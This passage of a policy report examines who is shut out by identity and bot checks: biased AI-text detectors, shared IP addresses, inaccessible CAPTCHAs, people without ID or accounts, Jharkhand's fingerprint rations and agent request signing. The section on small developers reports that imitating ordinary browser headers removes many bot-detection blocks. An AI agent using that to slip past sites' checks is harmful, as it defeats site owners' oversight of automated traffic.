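Sealed names conflict with the requirement that nobody can trace a holder even if the issuer and services work together, at least if the issuer is one of the bodies that share the key. People would also have to trust future governments, because a parliament could add new grounds for opening records, and these might apply to records created under stricter rules. Hackers would have a strong reason to steal the key. The risk seems easier to justify for payments, where banks already keep names, than for political speech, where the possibility of exposure could keep people quiet.

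A court order also reveals only the name on the credential. If a fraudster rented the credential, the name is that of the lender, who may never have met the fraudster. If an agent that no one controls used it, the name would also be the lender's. Investigators could question the lender and the issuer could cancel the credential, but the agent could continue with another one.

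## Whom do these checks shut out?

These checks shut out many honest people who have no credentials of their own, though a fraudster can rent someone else's. They also shut out some people who have every document they need, because a detector misclassifies them as software or a bank considers customers like them too risky.

### Writers whom text detectors flag

The best-known evidence that text detectors treat groups unequally comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the Americans' as AI-generated, as Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) recount in *Different Time, Different Language*. All seven flagged the same 18 essays by Chinese students.

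People with a small vocabulary tend to choose common words, and many early detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that covers the same experiment, reports that the false flags fell sharply after ChatGPT rewrote the students' essays with more native-sounding words.

Newer tests find smaller and less consistent gaps. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by US school students, including 10,664 by students still learning English. Most detectors flagged the learners' essays as AI-written more often than other students' essays, but the effect was strong in only four. Non-White learners were flagged more often than White learners. The detector that best separated human from AI essays in the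 benchmark gave learners and native speakers almost identical average scores, so better detectors may remove much of the unfairness.

Al Ali and colleagues found that AI-text detectors had no systematic bias against learners of Czech, whose grammar mistakes made their wording less predictable and offset their smaller vocabulary. One simple detector wrongly flagged 8.7% of the learners' essays and 6.2% of native children's, a difference that could be due to chance. The same detector flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) suggests that formal, template-like writing can look machine-made whoever writes it. Some of the apparent bias against a group may therefore come from the conditions in which its members usually write.

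Whether a text is flagged can depend more on the detector than on the writer. *Style as a Confound* tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, before and after a professional editor revised them. The table shows how often four of the detectors flagged texts written before ChatGPT's release.

| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
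| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |

Editing helped authors with one detector and hurt them with another, so an author who doesn't know which detector a publisher uses can't know whether editing will help. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it measures how often detectors misclassify non-native writers' work but not whether they do so more often than with native writers' work.

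The evidence that AI-text detectors wrongly flag autistic writers more often than others is weak. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran an OpenAI detector from 2019 on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The gap is small, the detector is old, and the researchers had to infer who was autistic from where people posted. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of US teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers.

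### Visitors mistaken for bots

Many internet providers, especially mobile ones, don't have enough network addresses for all their customers, so they put hundreds or thousands of people behind one. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed, of Cloudflare, found that websites limited requests from these shared addresses three times as often as requests from others. Yet Cloudflare's software classed an average of only 7% of requests from shared addresses as coming from bots, against 13.1% elsewhere. The likely cause is that site owners set rules that treat each address as one visitor. Africa relies most heavily on shared addresses, and much of Asia also uses them. A traveller there can lose access to an airline's site because of what someone else using the same address did.

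In early 2025 Cloudflare admitted that its checks were also blocking some people who used lesser-known browsers such as Pale Moon and SeaMonkey, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare admits security tool is blocking some challenger browsers*. *The most-seen UI on the Internet?*, by Bacevicius, Foppa and Elmore, reports that Cloudflare shows its checks 7.67 billion times a day. If even one check in 10,000 wrongly stopped a person, it would happen 767,000 times a day.

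People who use screen readers, software that reads a page aloud, find CAPTCHAs the most frustrating obstacle on the web by a notable margin, according to a survey with 1,539 respondents by the accessibility organisation WebAIM. Audio versions shut out deaf people, and sliding puzzles are hard for people with limited hand control, as the Luxembourg government's accessibility site explains in *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (2025).

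*ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) found that people with ordinary sight succeeded in 82.5% of attempts at Google's reCAPTCHA. The rate was 71% for people with poor sight who wore their glasses and 48% for those without them. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers were promoting a rival test and the group with ordinary sight had only 30 people.

Login codes can fail in a similar way. *Broken Access* (2026), a study of screen readers and login methods, found that a confirmation phone call can start while the screen reader is still reading the instructions. If an airline asked for a new confirmation before each purchase, screen reader users would risk the same problem at every booking.

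For some disabled people, an agent may be the easiest way to use a badly designed site. An airline that blocks undeclared agents also blocks a blind traveller who relies on one, and that traveller may be unable to solve a CAPTCHA either.

### People without documents or accounts

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. Over half are children whose births have not been registered. In most regions nearly all adults have an ID, but in Sub-Saharan Africa only about 80% do, and in nine countries there the share is below 70%. In Niger, men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to have an ID.

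About 41% of adults without ID say they can't buy a SIM card, so they may also not be able to get the text-message codes that many websites require.

Payment checks exclude more adults than document checks do. The World Bank's *Mobile phone technology powers saving surge in developing economies* (2025) reports that about 1.3 billion adults have no account with a bank or mobile-money service, and that 530 million of them own a smartphone. These smartphone owners could run an AI agent but couldn't link it to a card. Better documents would help only some of the adults without accounts, because *The Global Findex Database 2025* (World Bank, 2025) reports that lack of money is the main barrier to having one. Few of them are trying to buy plane tickets, but many could want an email address, a forum account or a place on a freelance site.

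People who have documents can still fail the check that matches them to those documents. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues tested five commercial products for remote identity checks on 3,991 people in 2024. Two products treated all demographic groups alike, but one of them still refused about one genuine person in ten. A third product refused Black people and people with darker skin more often than others.

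In a system that allows one credential per person, a false match shuts out a genuine newcomer by marking them as already enrolled, whereas at a bank it lets an impostor in. The risk to newcomers grows with the number of people enrolled. If each comparison had a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match, a newcomer compared with 17 million others would have a 1.7% chance of being wrongly refused.

### Food rations in Jharkhand

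The Indian state of Jharkhand provides unusually good evidence on what happens when an identity check becomes compulsory. India's Aadhaar system gives residents a number linked to their fingerprints and irises. Jharkhand began to require a fingerprint check against Aadhaar when households collected subsidised food, partly to stop shopkeepers from diverting grain. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020) tested the change in a randomised experiment in an area with 15 million recipients, comparing places that had introduced the check with similar places that had not.

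The requirement did not reduce diversion by itself, and it made collecting food slightly more costly for the average household. For the 23% of recipients who had not already registered an Aadhaar number, the value of benefits fell by 10%, and the chance of receiving nothing rose by about 2.8 percentage points. Across the area's 15 million recipients, that would mean roughly 97,000 people losing their rations altogether (15 million × 23% × 2.8%).

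Jharkhand later used the fingerprint records to work out how much grain each shop should still have and cut deliveries accordingly. This reduced diversion, but it also reduced what genuine recipients got. A website that refuses a customer usually does less damage, since the customer can often go elsewhere. A refusal by a benefits office or the only bank in a town is closer to the Jharkhand case.

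### Closed accounts

Some people pass every identity check and still lose their account. Eight large UK banks closed more than 140,000 business accounts in a year, according to figures Parliament's Treasury Committee published in 2024. For about 4,200 of them, the bank cited its "risk appetite", meaning that it didn't want that kind of customer. The rest were closed for other reasons, some of them routine, so the larger figure overstates the problem.

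A bank can reach this decision without suspecting any particular person. Suppose an account earns the bank $100 a year, and a customer who launders money would cost it $1 million in fines and investigations. If more than one in 10,000 customers in a group launders money, the bank saves money by closing the whole group's accounts, even though nearly all of those customers may have done nothing wrong.

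If one agent product accounts for slightly more fraud than others, a bank or card network may find it cheaper to refuse every customer who uses it than to investigate them one by one.

### Small developers and home-made agents

A company such as OpenAI can sign its agent's requests because the agent runs on its own computers, where it can keep the private key secret. An open-source agent that people download can't work this way. If the project shipped its key with the software, anyone could copy the key and sign as the project. Each user would need a domain and a key of their own, and most sites would not recognize that domain.

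Tools without a recognised signature already have more trouble getting into websites. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) sent automated browsers to 10,000 popular websites, as researchers do when they study online tracking. A common set-up that runs Chromium without a visible window was blocked on 15% of sites, while the other three set-ups were blocked on 7%. Bot detection caused 82% of the blocks. Changing the browser's request headers removed three-quarters of the blocks that only the windowless set-up had met. A developer who imitates an ordinary browser therefore gets into more sites than one who keeps the tool's default headers.

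Members of the IETF group on Web Bot Auth feared that signing would give a few companies control. Their *DRAFT Charter* called for particular attention to barriers facing new bots and warned against new "choke points" around the identity of automated software. The charter that the IETF adopted is milder. It directs the group to consider the extra burden on bots and websites while "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks", and to address the effects on the openness of the web.

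Supporters can answer that the design has no central register for anyone to control. The charter ties a bot's identity to something that already exists, such as a domain name, which usually costs $10 to $20 a year. Creating and publishing a key is free. A student could register a domain and publish a key in an afternoon, and no company could stop the student from signing.

That answers the worry about identity well, but a site also has to decide whom to admit. Checking thousands of unknown domains takes work, so most sites will probably rely on lists kept by Cloudflare, Visa or Mastercard. Whetstone's coffee-price crawler had a valid signature but still couldn't get into Shopify's stores from a cloud server. Control over which agents get in can therefore shift from whoever runs the register of names to whoever keeps the list of approved ones.

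Small browser makers have already faced similar problems. In a post on Slashdot's *Cloudflare Accused of Blocking Niche Browsers*, a reader said that the 2025 blocks had lasted more than six weeks and that Cloudflare had asked developers to sign non-disclosure agreements. Cloudflare later opened a program that browser makers can apply to join, which Lee and Payne describe in *Announcing the Cloudflare Browser Developer Program*. The program gives small developers someone to contact, but they still need a private company's help to reach websites it doesn't own.

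Charging for approval also favours fraudsters over volunteers. A fraudster who expects to make $10,000 can easily pay a $100 registration fee, but the fee is an obstacle for a volunteer whose agent earns nothing.

### Ways to refuse fewer people

An airline could accept a signed request, an account with a good history, a card payment or a phone code, so that a customer who lacks one can use another. Some customers would still be shut out, because people who lack one proof are more likely to lack others. If 10% of customers lacked each of three proofs and the gaps were unrelated, only 0.1% would lack all three. But going by the World Bank's SIM card figure, about four in ten adults without ID could not receive a phone code unless they borrowed a phone. Accepting more proofs also helps attackers, who will choose the one that is cheapest to get, often a phone code. Accepting several proofs therefore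 works best when weaker ones give access to less.

**Appeal to a person.** The evidence on human judgement is mixed. The expert annotators in the study by Stowe and colleagues showed no significant bias against any group, but they correctly judged whether a person or a model had written an essay only 45% to 53% of the time. In an experiment that *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites, five people who used language models every day made one mistake on 300 articles. An appeal could work well if the reviewers have enough experience with these models. They probably shouldn't see the detector's verdict first, since in another experiment the paper cites, an "AI" label changed readers' opinions more than the text did.

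A reviewer can judge whether a customer is real more easily than who wrote a text, because the reviewer can ask questions or look at past bookings. But appeals take a lot of time to review. If a detector wrongly flags 9,900 people in a million visits and all of them appeal, reviewing the appeals at five minutes each takes 825 hours. Appeals can also require people to submit sensitive data, as Discord's age appeals did before hackers stole the ID photos.

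**Lower limits for unverified users.** India lets banks open "small accounts" for people without the usual documents, with a maximum balance of 50,000 rupees (around $600). About 90% of Indian adults now have an account, according to the World Bank's 2025 figures. Small accounts are not the only reason, because Aadhaar, which caused some people in Jharkhand to lose their food, also made it much easier for many others to open an ordinary account.

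Shopify's limits on anonymous agents follow the same idea. Limits do little against a fraudster who needs only one ticket, so the airline might also delay issuing a ticket to an unverified buyer until the payment looks safe.

**Low-stakes actions need no identity check.** A visitor who looks up a timetable or compares fares can do little harm, and the airline gains little from knowing who they are. The main burden is traffic, which the airline can control by slowing visitors who request too many pages. It would have to set a higher limit for IP addresses that many people share. Giotsas and Fayed report that Cloudflare can now recognise these with 98% accuracy, but they do not measure how many people this has spared from being blocked.

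The Jharkhand experiment gives some support for dropping checks that achieve little, because the fingerprint requirement by itself excluded people without reducing diversion. Other checks may still be useful, so a site that removes one should watch whether abuse rises. The airline could start by removing checks on fare searches, where a mistake wastes some computing power, and keep its stricter checks for payments and account changes.
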